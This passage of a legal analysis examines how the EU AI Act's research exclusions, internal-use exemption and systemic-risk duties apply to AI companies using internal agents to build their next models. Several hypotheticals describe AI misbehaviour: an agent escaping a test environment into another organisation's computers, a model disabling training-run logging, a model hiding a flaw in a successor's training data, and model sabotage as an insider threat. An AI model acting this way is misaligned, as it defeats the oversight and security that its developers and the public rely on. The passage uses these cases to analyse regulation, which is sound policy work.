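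The passage Pistillo quotes from recital 159 of the GDPR treats applied work as a form of science, unlike recital 25 of the AI Act. REACH is therefore closer to the AI Act in structure, although its subject is further from AI. Neither comparison binds a court, but a court could cite the GDPR to show that companies can do science, and REACH to show that some of their scientists' work doesn't count.

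### A general model that automates AI research

If a company connects a general model to its code and computing cluster and uses the resulting agent only for AI research, it could make a serious case that Article 2(6) excludes the agent. Machine learning is an academic discipline, and companies publish in its conferences and journals. Wernick and Meding observe that research units at Google and Meta do work similar to that of universities, and regard such units as a borderline case of science. They report that commentators have accepted that the work of a unit such as Google Health could sometimes fall under the scientific exclusion. Meszaros and colleagues similarly think the exclusion depends on whether the activity is exclusively scientific research, and that an organisation's public or private status is only an indication.

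The wording of Article 2(6) also gives the company some support. It covers scientific research "and development", so the legislature cannot have meant to exclude only abstract theory. Agents can also take part in work that looks like ordinary science. Pistillo mentions the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that he describes as an early proof of concept for fully automatic scientific discovery in machine learning.

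The case against the company is stronger, because a regulator only has to show that the company fails one of the conditions. The company trained the general model to do many things, and may already sell access to it, so it did not develop the model specifically for science. The agent's tasks may also include ordinary product work. The agents in OpenAI's research organisation, for example, write some of the software that runs finished models for users. Even if the company limited its agent to experiments, the results would go into a model it meant to sell. Publishing some of those results would not make the work purely scientific.

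Drug companies are a useful comparison because they also do commercial research with AI. Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules* reports that EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, thinks companies using AI to discover and develop drugs will probably be exempt. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, EFPIA also believes that the rules on high-risk AI would not govern most uses of AI in medicines research even if neither research exclusion applied.

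EFPIA's position may not help AI companies, even though drug research also aims at products. Recital 25 refers to product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models". A drug company that uses AI to find a molecule is developing a drug, so its work arguably does not fit that description, but a company that uses AI to build a better model to sell fits it exactly. Article 2(6) could therefore cover a purpose-built tool for drug discovery but not an AI company's research agent.

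A model that the company trained only for AI research and never sold would be a closer case. It could meet the conditions on development and sole purpose, leaving only the question of whether the research was scientific. The research would not count as scientific under Pistillo's purpose criterion if it aimed to make AI more capable or to improve the training process, but it could under the GDPR's definition. A company that sold nothing and had no product planned would have the best argument that the exclusion applies, though a regulator might reply that its investors expected a product eventually.

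Wernick and Meding doubt that either Article 2(6) or Article 2(8) covers general-purpose models, because they think recitals 97 and 109 suggest separate exceptions for such models. Recital 97 has its own "sole purpose" condition, which covers research, development and prototyping before release. They ask how prototyping could ever be the sole purpose of a systemic-risk model.

### A general model inside a purpose-built system

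The company might concede that its model is general but argue that the agent qualifies for the exclusion because its tools, instructions and permissions are useful only for scientific experiments. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems "or" AI models, and Pistillo thinks the "or" leaves open whether one can qualify without the other. If it can, the agent, as a system, could be outside the Act even though the model inside it is not. He notes that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view.

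Testing the system and the model separately seems right in principle. A telescope is a scientific instrument even if it contains an ordinary computer, and a laboratory could reasonably build a purely scientific AI system around a general model. But an AI system includes its model, which provides most of a research agent's capability. If any specialised addition were enough, a company could write a page of instructions about experiments and call the result a new scientific system. Recital 25's rule that other AI systems used for research stay within the Act would then have little effect. A court would need to ask how much of the system its developers had built for science, and whether it could do other work without much change.

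Even if this argument succeeded, it would help the company only a little. The company would avoid the modest duties that apply to an ordinary system in service, but it would still have its duties for a general model that it had already released. The argument could help more with an unreleased model, because one important way the Act can cover such a model depends on the system around it being in service.

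### Whether a successor model is "output"

Article 2(6) also excludes the "output" of scientific systems and models. The Act applies to some providers and deployers outside the Union when somebody in the Union uses their system's output, so this exclusion may be meant to keep an excluded system's results from bringing it under the Act. If a biologist in Paris uses a prediction from the fruit fly model, that use does not bring the prediction under the Act.

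If an AI company's research agent qualified as scientific, and the agent designed and trained a new model, the company might use the phrase to claim that the Act also excluded the new model, as the agent's output. The definition of an AI system gives this claim some support, because the words "such as" before its list of outputs ("predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions") leave room for others.

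The argument is weak when people and several systems share the work. An agent that writes training code has produced the code, but the successor model comes from running that code on a large amount of data, and human engineers make many choices along the way. The argument becomes stronger as agents take over more of the process. An agent that planned the whole project, wrote all the code, started the run and selected the final version would have produced the successor in the ordinary sense.

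Even then, the exclusion should not extend to the successor. The successor is itself an AI model, and Article 2(6) sets conditions for excluding AI models. If those conditions didn't apply to a model produced by another model, a company could keep a commercial chatbot outside the Act by having a scientific agent build it. EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly, and they would have good reason to do so here. The better reading is that "output" covers results such as text, data and code, while any new system or model must meet the conditions separately.

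The same reasoning applies to training data. Text that a model organism writes during an experiment is output, and the Act does not apply to output as such. If the company trains a commercial model on that text, the Act applies to that model as it would to any other commercial model.

### Critics who find the exclusion too narrow

Many academics who write about Article 2(6) worry more that the Act will cover universities than that AI companies will escape it. Wernick and Meding are mainly concerned about publication. Machine learning researchers routinely upload their models and code to public websites when they publish a paper, and major conferences such as NeurIPS encourage this. Because Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, Wernick and Meding conclude that publishing a system falls outside the exclusion, even if the researchers built it purely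 for science.

Meszaros and colleagues instead read the paragraph as exempting a system if its developers built it solely for research and then either put it into service or placed it on the market solely for research. Their reading is more sensible in practice but has less support in the wording. Public release raises a further problem, which Pistillo attributes to a 2023 paper by Philipp Hacker and others. Research is probably no longer a system's sole purpose once anyone can download it and use it for something else. Sharing a model organism only with named laboratories would be much safer under all these readings.

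Wernick and Meding consider several replies. One is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of science. They answer that the Act already reflects this through its exceptions, which do not cover everything scientists do. Another is that academic publication is not a commercial activity, but they interpret "commercial activity" broadly. This reply seems stronger than they allow for a university that occasionally posts a small experimental model, because the Blue Guide takes account of how regularly somebody supplies products and what kind of supplier they are. An AI company would find it much harder to make this argument.

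They also hold that the research exceptions do not cover practices the Act prohibits, such as certain manipulative techniques, so in-house research on a prohibited system could lead to liability. This would matter to a team that deliberately trained a model to manipulate people. But Article 2(6) exempts the models it covers from the whole Regulation, including its prohibitions. The wording therefore seems to exempt even a manipulative model if it is used only for genuine scientific experiments.

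Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models rather than complete systems, to state that they share them solely for scientific research, and to restrict access accordingly. They admit that this does not work well for general-purpose models. They would prefer the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation, with safeguards against companies using publication to avoid their duties.

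Other critics share much of this view. Wernick and Meding, citing Finck's 2025 article, describe the exclusion as precarious in practice. They also cite Liane Colonna on how hard it is for researchers to foresee when their work will fall outside the exclusion, especially in partnerships with private companies. Kostov (2026) finds it remarkable that even a complete exclusion of scientific research can seem to protect scientists too little, and connects the problem to the words "sole purpose". Bizzaro and Napolitano blame an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research, and fear that researchers will choose projects that are easy to justify legally over more ambitious ones.

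Colonna's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) also raises the opposite concern, with a subtitle that asks whether the exemption is a "mechanism for regulatory arbitrage". Regulatory arbitrage means exploiting gaps or ambiguities in the law to avoid stricter rules. Meszaros and colleagues describe how a company could do this by developing a model under the label of scientific research and later moving it to commercial use, having avoided the early costs of compliance.

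The two concerns need different remedies. Universities mainly need assurance that they can publish and work with companies without losing the exclusion. A broader definition of scientific research would provide some of that assurance, but would also help AI companies claim that their research agents are scientific. A rule specifically allowing non-commercial publication would help universities without having that effect.

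In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which sets out its plans for 2026, the European Commission reported that stakeholders had asked how to apply Articles 2(6) and 2(8) in practice, and promised to prioritise clarifying this. It singled out preclinical research and product development for medicines and medical devices, but did not mention AI companies that use AI to develop their own models.

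## An unreleased model that does a company's research work

Suppose engineers at an AI company's Dublin office use A, a model that is stronger than any on sale and unavailable to customers. The company has connected A to its code and computing cluster, creating a research agent that the engineers use to write training code and run experiments for the next model, B. The engineers finished testing the agent months ago, so the development exclusion no longer covers it. As a general model, A would also fail the "sole purpose" test in the scientific research exclusion.

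The company's remaining argument is that it has never placed A on the market. If that argument succeeds, a company can keep its strongest model outside the rules for general-purpose models as long as it keeps the model in-house.

That period was six months for GPT-4. Pistillo quotes METR's May 2026 estimate of a two-month average lead, which suggests that the gap is now shorter. But the estimate measures a lead in capability, not how long each model stays in-house. A company may never release some models. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI called one of the models involved in its July 2026 security incident an "internal-only research model".

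Even two months can matter, because by the time a company releases one model, its staff may already be using the next. A company with a steady lead therefore nearly always has some unreleased model in use.

### The agent as a system in service

The agent is easier to classify than the model inside it. The company appears to have put the agent into service "for own use in the Union" by giving the Dublin engineers access to it. Pistillo reaches this conclusion by examining each term of the definition. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word to explain what making a product available means, so he infers that supplying a product and making it available are equivalent. The definition of an AI system does not depend on who enters the input or uses the output, so a system that only employees use is still an AI system. Article 2 contains no general exception for internal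 use.

A company can probably supply a system to itself, because the words "for own use" would otherwise have no function, and courts avoid interpretations that leave part of a provision without effect. An internal agent with only a code name can probably also be put into service, even though a provider must do this "under its own name or trademark". Companies rarely brand the tools they build for themselves, so a strict branding condition would defeat the rule on own use in most of the cases it was written for.

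Even if a court accepted one of these objections, Article 2(1)(b) would still cover the company as a deployer located in the Union, regardless of who built the system. Pistillo adds that the Code of Practice calls for companies to describe how they use a model, including to develop other models, which suggests that its drafters saw research work as an ordinary use. The Code is voluntary and concerns models, so this support is modest, but the wording of the Act is clear enough without it.

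Pistillo thinks it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". A company whose engineers work in Dublin is one of the easiest cases to decide. The answer is less obvious for a company that keeps its researchers and computers outside the EU.

### From the agent to the model inside it

The duties that best suit a model as capable as A are the Act's duties for models, which apply to a provider that places a model on the market. According to Recital 97, when a provider integrates its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems.

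Under this argument, the company put an agent into service in the Union when it gave the agent to staff in its Dublin office. Because the company developed A and built it into that agent, A counts as placed on the market, although no customer has ever used it, and the company has the duties of a model provider.

Pistillo considers this the most persuasive route to covering an internal model, largely because a model on its own can do little research. It needs access to code, computing power and information before it can run an experiment, and a company that provides these has built a system around it. He gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. If integrating a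 model into a system and putting that system into service internally are enough for the Act to apply, few models that do useful research will fall outside it.

The objection is that the articles bring models under the Act only when they are marketed, not when they are put into service internally. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, finds this objection unpersuasive because of recital 97. But a recital is a weak basis for a legal duty. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a rule but cannot itself constitute one. He relies on a similar principle when he refuses to let recital 109 widen the scientific research exclusion, and a company could use that principle against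 his reading of recital 97.

The outcome depends on whether the words "placing on the market" can reasonably have the meaning that recital 97 gives them. The phrase requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and Pistillo shows that EU law sometimes interprets this requirement broadly. The Blue Guide equates commercial activity with a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation goes further and includes goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". If the AI Act were interpreted the same way, a company would place a model on the market whenever it gave the model to its staff for business purposes, even without recital 97.

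That would be too broad. Pistillo doubts that it respects the natural meaning of the phrase and points out that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The comparison with the deforestation law also weakens his argument, because that law expressly includes own use in its definition, while the AI Act has a separate term for own use and applies it to systems. Still, these definitions show that the words are flexible. Recitals are supposed to explain how a law's terms apply, so a court could decide that recital 97 does this for a company that integrates its own model.

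The recital's next sentence is better evidence that the legislature meant to cover some internal models. It provides that the model duties "should in any case not apply" to certain purely internal uses. That sentence would be unnecessary if internal use could never trigger those duties.

Pistillo also argues that leaving internal models out would distort enforcement, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but not those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more dangerous. This overstates the problem. If A were excluded from the model rules, the Act would still cover the agent, and the same duties would apply to it as to any other system in service. The company would escape the duties on systemic risk. That would still be odd, since recital 110 mentions models "training other models" among the risks the legislature had in mind. But a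 released model can train other models too, so the recital does not prove that the legislature was thinking of models that companies keep to themselves.

### Whether building the next product is "essential"

Even if integration counts as placing A on the market, the company may be able to rely on the sentence about internal uses. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this exemption applies only if the internal processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

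The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restate this exemption as an example of what counts as placing a model on the market. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reproduces the example from section 3.1.2. A company places a model on the market if it uses the model in an internal process that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in one that affects the rights of people in the Union. The other examples in Freshfields' list, such as a download, a mobile app or access through an application programming interface, all involve people outside the company.

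Pistillo quotes only the words "used for internal processes" and takes them to confirm that placing on the market includes a company's own business use in general. The full example supports a narrower claim, because the Commission would have had no reason to add the conditions if every business use counted. The example does confirm that, in the Commission's view, a company can place a model on the market without letting anyone outside the company use it.

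The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats both conditions. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Academic opinion of the guidelines is mixed. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2026) find tensions between the guidelines and the text of the Act, and argue that the scope of the model provisions leaves loopholes. The guidelines are a good indication of what the AI Office would argue about A, but are less reliable for predicting how the Court of Justice would rule.

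The law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) says the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, subject to the same two conditions. In one of its two examples, a financial technology company develops a model that helps its staff prepare investment recommendations. Clients never use the model, but it is essential to the service they receive, so the company is a model provider. In the other, a company's model helps employees draft internal reports and summarise their work, and the Act does not apply.

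A research agent is somewhere between the two. The financial company's clients would notice at once if it switched off its model, whereas if the Dublin office switched off A, the company's existing customers would notice nothing and B would arrive later. A resembles the report-drafting model in that respect. But the reports stay inside the company, while the company uses A's code to train a model that customers will eventually buy.

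The company would argue that developing a product and providing it are different activities. The Act's definition of a provider treats developing a system or model and then placing it on the market as separate steps. The company would add that A is useful but not essential, because people still have to finish or repair much of its work, as they do at OpenAI. Companies also built their earlier models without such agents.

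A regulator would reply that a company cannot provide a product that does not exist. It could also argue that a process is essential if the business depends on it, even if people could do the same work more slowly. When companies replace their best models every few months, a long delay might leave a company with nothing that customers want. The survey of what OpenAI's researchers would give up to keep their agents is useful evidence for this view, though it measures how much researchers value the agents, not whether the company could manage without them.

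The company's reading fits the word "providing" slightly better. If A only ran exploratory experiments, a court could reasonably find that it was not essential to any product. That position would be harder to defend if B's launch date depended on A's work. The answer can also change as the technology develops, because a process that people could easily take over this year may be essential to the company next year. Neither the recital nor the guidelines specify when a helpful tool becomes essential.

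In practice, the company may lose this argument because of other things its staff do with A. Agents in OpenAI's research organisation also write software for serving finished models to users, which a company needs to provide its service even in the narrowest sense. The same could be true if staff used A to maintain the safety filters on a public chatbot or to repair faults in a product. The exemption is for models used for "purely internal processes", and the duties attach to a model as a whole, so a company would probably lose the exemption over one use that is essential to its service. To rely on the exemption, a company would have to restrict what its staff could do with its best model and keep records showing that the restrictions worked. Most companies would find these restrictions a serious drawback, since the advantage of a general model is that anyone can use it for anything.

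### Effects on people's rights

The company must also show that its use of A does not affect the rights of natural persons. The work that supports research on training code may affect those rights, even if the research itself seems unlikely to. An agent that selects training data from the web will process names, opinions and photographs, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. An agent that reads the research team's messages to learn what they have already tried processes data about the company's employees.

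If any processing of personal data were enough to fail the condition, hardly any model would qualify for the exemption. Weil's example of a model that drafts internal reports would fail, because such reports usually mention people. The condition more plausibly refers to processes with real consequences for a person, such as hiring or pay decisions. On that reading, A would usually satisfy the condition while it wrote code, but not if managers used it to decide which engineers to promote.

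Accidents are harder to classify. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and enters another organisation's computers may well affect people's rights. The company would say that the process it set up affected nobody and that the break-in was not part of that process. A regulator could answer that the condition concerns effects, whatever the company intended. However, if a single accident could count as placing a model on the market, the company would learn that it had duties only after the harm those duties were meant to prevent.

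### Systemic-risk models and the research exception

The argument over "essential" may not matter for a model as strong as A. Immediately after the sentence on internal processes, recital 97 provides that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of the serious harm they could do. Given its position, this sentence is most naturally read as removing the exemption for the most advanced models, while leaving it available to a company that trains a modest model for its own back office.

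That reading has not appeared in the guidance. Neither the Commission's example, as Freshfields gives it, nor Weil's answer distinguishes systemic-risk models from others. The company could also argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply once a provider has placed a model on the market, so "always" adds nothing for A. But then the sentence would be redundant, because providers of systemic-risk models on the market already have those obligations under the articles.

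The company's last and perhaps best defence is the exception in Article 3(63) for models used in research before their release on the market. If A falls within that exception, it is not legally a general-purpose model, so it cannot be a systemic-risk model and the word "always" does not apply to it.

The exception and the integration rule each depend on the other. The exception lasts until the company places A on the market. Under the integration rule in recital 97, putting an agent built on A into service counts as placing A on the market. But that rule applies to the provider of a general-purpose model, and A is not one while the exception lasts. A lawyer would therefore conclude that the Act covers A if they started with the integration rule, but not if they started with the exception.

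Recital 97 narrows the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. That wording would rule out a company whose lawyers use A to review contracts, but not one that gave A only to its researchers, since building B is research and development in any ordinary sense. Read this way, the exception could exempt an internal model that designed its own successor, a use the Code of Practice treats as a source of systemic risk, while the rules could still cover one that planned marketing campaigns.

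The exception more plausibly covers a model only while people are still working on it. A prototype is an early version of something, and "before they are placed on the market" describes a stage a model passes through on its way to release. Once the company puts A to work in an agent that its staff depend on, A has left that stage. Pistillo reaches a similar conclusion, though mainly through integration.

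The guidelines are easier to reconcile with this narrower reading. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run. It expects the provider to estimate the computing power before that run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The notice may therefore be due before training ends. If the definition excluded every model used for development until its release, there would be no systemic-risk model to report at that point. A defender of the literal reading could reply that the notice concerns a model the provider plans to release. That would explain the duty for most models, but a company with no plan to release A would never have to give notice.

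A footnote in the guidelines also hints at which research the Commission wanted to spare. The draft had suggested 10^22 computing operations as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and the final text raised it to 10^23. In the footnote, the Commission explains that several smaller models in the draft's examples came from non-commercial bodies, such as academic groups, which had trained them only for research. The Commission considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. A commercial company's strongest model has little in common with these small research models.

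The Act very probably covers the agent. The case that it also covers A is good if the company uses A widely. The case is weaker if the company confines A to researchers, because the exception in Article 3(63) is in the law itself, while the best arguments against applying it come from a recital and guidelines.

### What the company would have to do about the agent

Even if the Act covers the agent, the company would have only the modest duties that apply to any system in service, unless the agent is high-risk.

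A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one, but a research agent is neither. A system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for, and two of the uses the Act lists are close enough to a research agent's to be worth checking.

The employment category includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate their performance. An agent that only writes code does neither. But a company might ask its agent to manage the research queue, and the agent might learn to give difficult experiments to the engineers who had completed similar ones fastest. That would arguably be task allocation based on behaviour, which would make the agent high-risk even though its main job was research. Assigning experiments to whoever was free would not make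 it high-risk.

The critical infrastructure category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include data centres. The Act's examples include systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. According to LexBlog, guidelines on high-risk AI interpret safety functions broadly and may include detecting hazards, predicting faults and shutting equipment down. An agent that watches a training run and stops it when something goes wrong sounds similar, but it normally protects the run rather than the building or the people in it. The agent would come much closer to this category if the company let it control the data centre's cooling or power supply.

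Most research agents will therefore not be high-risk, and Article 14, on human oversight, will not apply to them. That article requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools that rank job applicants, so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The Act has no equivalent rule for ordinary systems that would prevent the Dublin office from letting its agent change the training code and launch B's training run without anyone's approval.

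### What the company would have to do about the model

If A counts as placed on the market, the basic duties of a model provider apply, and some of them are poorly suited to an unreleased model. The company would have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office and adopt a copyright policy, which it could do as easily as for any other model. The duty to give information to outside developers who build systems on A would have no effect, because there are no such developers. The company would also have to publish a summary of A's training content, which could reveal the model's existence to competitors.

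Because of this awkwardness, the company can argue that the legislature was thinking mainly of released models, since duties to inform customers and the public make most sense for a model they can use. The argument is much less convincing for the extra duties on systemic-risk models, such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. A company can do all of that for an unreleased model, and theft may be a greater danger while the model is more capable than anything on sale.

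The guidelines treat the stages of a model's development as one model. If the company put an early version of A to work in March and continued training it until May, the Commission would presumably regard A as one model that had been on the market since March. It would therefore be hard to convince a regulator that follows the guidelines that each snapshot has a separate legal status under the model duties. That idea still makes sense for the development exclusion, which concerns activities.

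The company might accept that A is a general-purpose model but argue that a model without customers poses no systemic risk. Article 52(2) allows a provider to show that a model above the computing threshold exceptionally presents no such risk. The company could hardly claim that A lacked advanced capabilities, since A is stronger than any model on sale, so it would have to argue that A is safe because only its own staff can use it. The Commission would probably reject this argument, because under its guidelines a provider cannot escape classification by pointing to measures that reduce the risk, and restricting access looks like such a measure. The duties would still apply while the Commission considered the argument.

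## A released model that helps build its successor

Suppose the company now sells A in the Union, while its engineers still use the research agent built on A to prepare the next model, B. Training A took 5 × 10^25 computing operations, five times the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The development exclusion ended for A when the company released it, so the duties on systemic-risk models apply. The company would have more time only if it had released A before 2 August 2025, in which case it would have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

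The Act clearly covers A, but it is less obvious how much the Act requires of the company when A does work that no customer sees.

### Article 55 and models that train other models

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The text in RGPD's *Article 55* also requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from a model's development, release or use.

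The article does not limit "use" to customers. An engineer who tells the agent to launch a training run is using A, so the company has to consider the systemic risks of that use. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page supports this reading, because it lists models "training other models" among the risks, along with models that copy themselves.

The company could object that a systemic risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", and that its research stays in its own offices. This objection works for some problems. If the agent wastes a month of computing power on badly designed experiments, only the company suffers. But if A hid a flaw in B's training data and nobody noticed, the company would pass the flaw on to every customer who bought B.

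### Research use in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how a company should assess such a risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice is much more detailed, with ten commitments and a larger number of measures. The independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired its drafting.

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists potential sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to automate AI research and development". It also lists access to tools and computing power, and the level of human oversight. Access and oversight depend on how the company sets up its agent as well as on A.

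The Code treats automated research as a source of risk, not as a separate risk. It matters mainly because it could lead to loss of control, one of four risks that Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to analyse. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the appendix lists a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as a possible cause. Signatories must write scenarios for how each risk could arise. A serious set of loss-of-control scenarios for A would be difficult to write without including the agent that works on B.

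Under Measure 1.2, the company must keep assessing A throughout its lifecycle. It runs light evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training or new access to tools. It must also do a full assessment at least before release, and again if it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds. Monitoring after release, under Measure 3.5, extends to AI systems that contain the company's own model and that the company itself deploys. The company therefore has to monitor A in the research agent as well as in its public chatbot.

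Measure 4.2 has the most direct effect on research. The company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Suppose monitoring shows that A sometimes disables the logging on training runs. The company might reasonably conclude that A is safe for customers, who cannot give it access to such runs, but not for the company's own researchers. It would then have to fix the problem or restrict the agent before they continued using it, though it could keep selling A.

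The company must describe all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". That would cover A writing B's training code, watching other agents for misbehaviour or grading B's answers. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The report must also describe at a high level how more advanced models may differ from current ones. If the agent discovered a much more efficient architecture, Measure 7.5 might require a summary of it.

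The security rules treat A itself as a possible threat. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include AI models. Appendix 4.4 covers sabotage by models, and its safeguards include isolating models in sandboxes and checking training data for signs of tampering. A company may use other safeguards that achieve the same objectives, but it cannot assume that data from its own model is safe.

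### What the Code leaves to the company

None of these measures forbids a company from using A to build B, or requires it to ask the AI Office first. The company defines the levels of risk it considers acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to justify those levels, make them measurable and base them on model capabilities, but the Code sets no level of research automation at which a company must stop.

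Pistillo cites 2025 versions of the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which set such levels for automated AI research. One of Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A signatory could use a level like this for loss of control, but could also choose a different capability, such as evading oversight.

The reporting duties are also looser for internal changes than for changes that reach customers. Suppose A's Model Report describes an agent that drafts code for engineers to review, and the company later allows the agent to launch training runs alone. Measure 7.6 lists a material change in a model's use as one example of a reason to update the report and repeat the full assessment. If the company deliberately changes A and releases the changed version, it must finish both tasks before the release. For a change in internal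 use, it only has to update the report within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the need. The agent could therefore be launching runs for weeks before the AI Office heard about it. During those weeks, only the company would be checking that the risk is acceptable, as Measure 4.2 still requires.

The reports can also be general. The Code does not require companies to report how many hours agents work, how much of the training code agents write or how often people intervene, so the AI Office might learn less from a Model Report than from the figures OpenAI published in September and November. The public may learn even less, since Measure 10.2 calls for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information. The Code also does not require a person to approve each training run.

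The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta is not on the list, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported its refusal. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing.

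A company that has not signed the Code still has the duties in Article 55. The article's second paragraph requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The company could argue that its own method of managing research agents is just as good, but not that research use is irrelevant, because the word "use" is in the article itself. Signing does not guarantee compliance, since the Code's stated objectives include a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it.

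### When a successor is a new model

The duties on A apply throughout its lifecycle, so the company needs to know whether B is a different model or a later version of A. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which the European Commission describes in its guidelines as the main run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Small experimental runs may come before it. Anything the provider does to the model later, including fine-tuning, is part of the same lifecycle, even after release.

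If the company fine-tunes A on a year of research logs and sells the result under a new name, the result is still the same model. But if it trains B from scratch in a large pre-training run, B is a new model, even if A designed the run and wrote some of the data.

B is harder to classify if engineers start with A's parameters and train them on far more data, using six times the computing power they used for A. B then looks like a version of A because this training follows A's large pre-training run, but the new run is itself large enough to be a foundational run. The Commission acknowledges that techniques such as merging models or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, make it difficult to separate models clearly. It therefore interprets "model" broadly, which favours treating B as a version of A.

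If another company modifies A using more than a third of A's original training compute, about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, the Commission will normally treat that company as the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises that this threshold does not apply to the original provider, whose later development never produces a new model. On that reading, A's own developer would not have a new model even if it retrained A with six times the original compute.

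Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper in Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on capabilities with far less than a third of the original computing power. Fine-tuning A in this way would not change its classification but might change its Model Report, because a material change in capabilities is another reason to repeat the assessment under Measure 7.6.

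The company may prefer B to count as a new model. If B is a version of A, the Commission would regard it as part of a model already on the market, and the duties would apply throughout B's training. If B is new, the company can argue that the development exclusion covers it until release.

### The two-week notice

Under Article 52, the two weeks for notifying the Commission start when a model meets the computing threshold, or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

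Suppose the company approves the plan for B on 1 March and begins a 90-day run on 1 April. It knows on 1 March that B will pass 10^25 operations, so the notice is due by 15 March. If B needs 3 × 10^26 operations and the run proceeds at a constant rate, B will cross the threshold on the third day. B might not reach customers until autumn. A company that has signed the Code must also have approved its safety framework within four weeks of the notice, although one that already sells A should have a framework in place.

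The company might reply that it is not yet B's provider, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model "and places it on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, supports the company's general position. It concludes that Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model both exclude models in research or development before release.

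The word "provider" must sometimes include a company that is still preparing to release a model, which weakens the argument based on that word. Article 54 requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative in the Union before they place a model on the market. That rule would make no sense if a company became a provider only on release.

The European Commission clearly thinks the notice can be due before release. When the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, it expected notices even from companies that were only planning to train a systemic-risk model, if they intended to put it on the market. Its FAQ also refers to notifying the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk". If a company fails to give notice, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company.

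For a model that a company intends to sell, the Commission's reading is better. According to recital 112, companies can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, and most companies finish the bulk of training before release. A court might still read the words "will be met" more narrowly, as applying only to models already on sale. The words would have some effect even then, because a company can keep training a released model until it crosses the threshold.

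### How much computing power counts towards B

The notice must state the estimated computing power to two significant figures and explain the method. The annex to the Commission's guidelines lists what a company should include in the estimate. As a general rule, the company should count all computing power that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment.

Suppose A has 500 billion parameters. Training a large language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), according to a common approximation given in the annex. At that rate, A's 5 × 10^25 operations correspond to about 17 trillion tokens of training data. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on one, or about 10^12 for A. The company has A write ten trillion tokens of practice problems and worked solutions, then keeps the best trillion for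 B. B's own training takes 3 × 10^26 operations. The other amounts in the table are also invented.

| Computing work | Operations | Does it count towards B? |
|---|---|---|
| Training B | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
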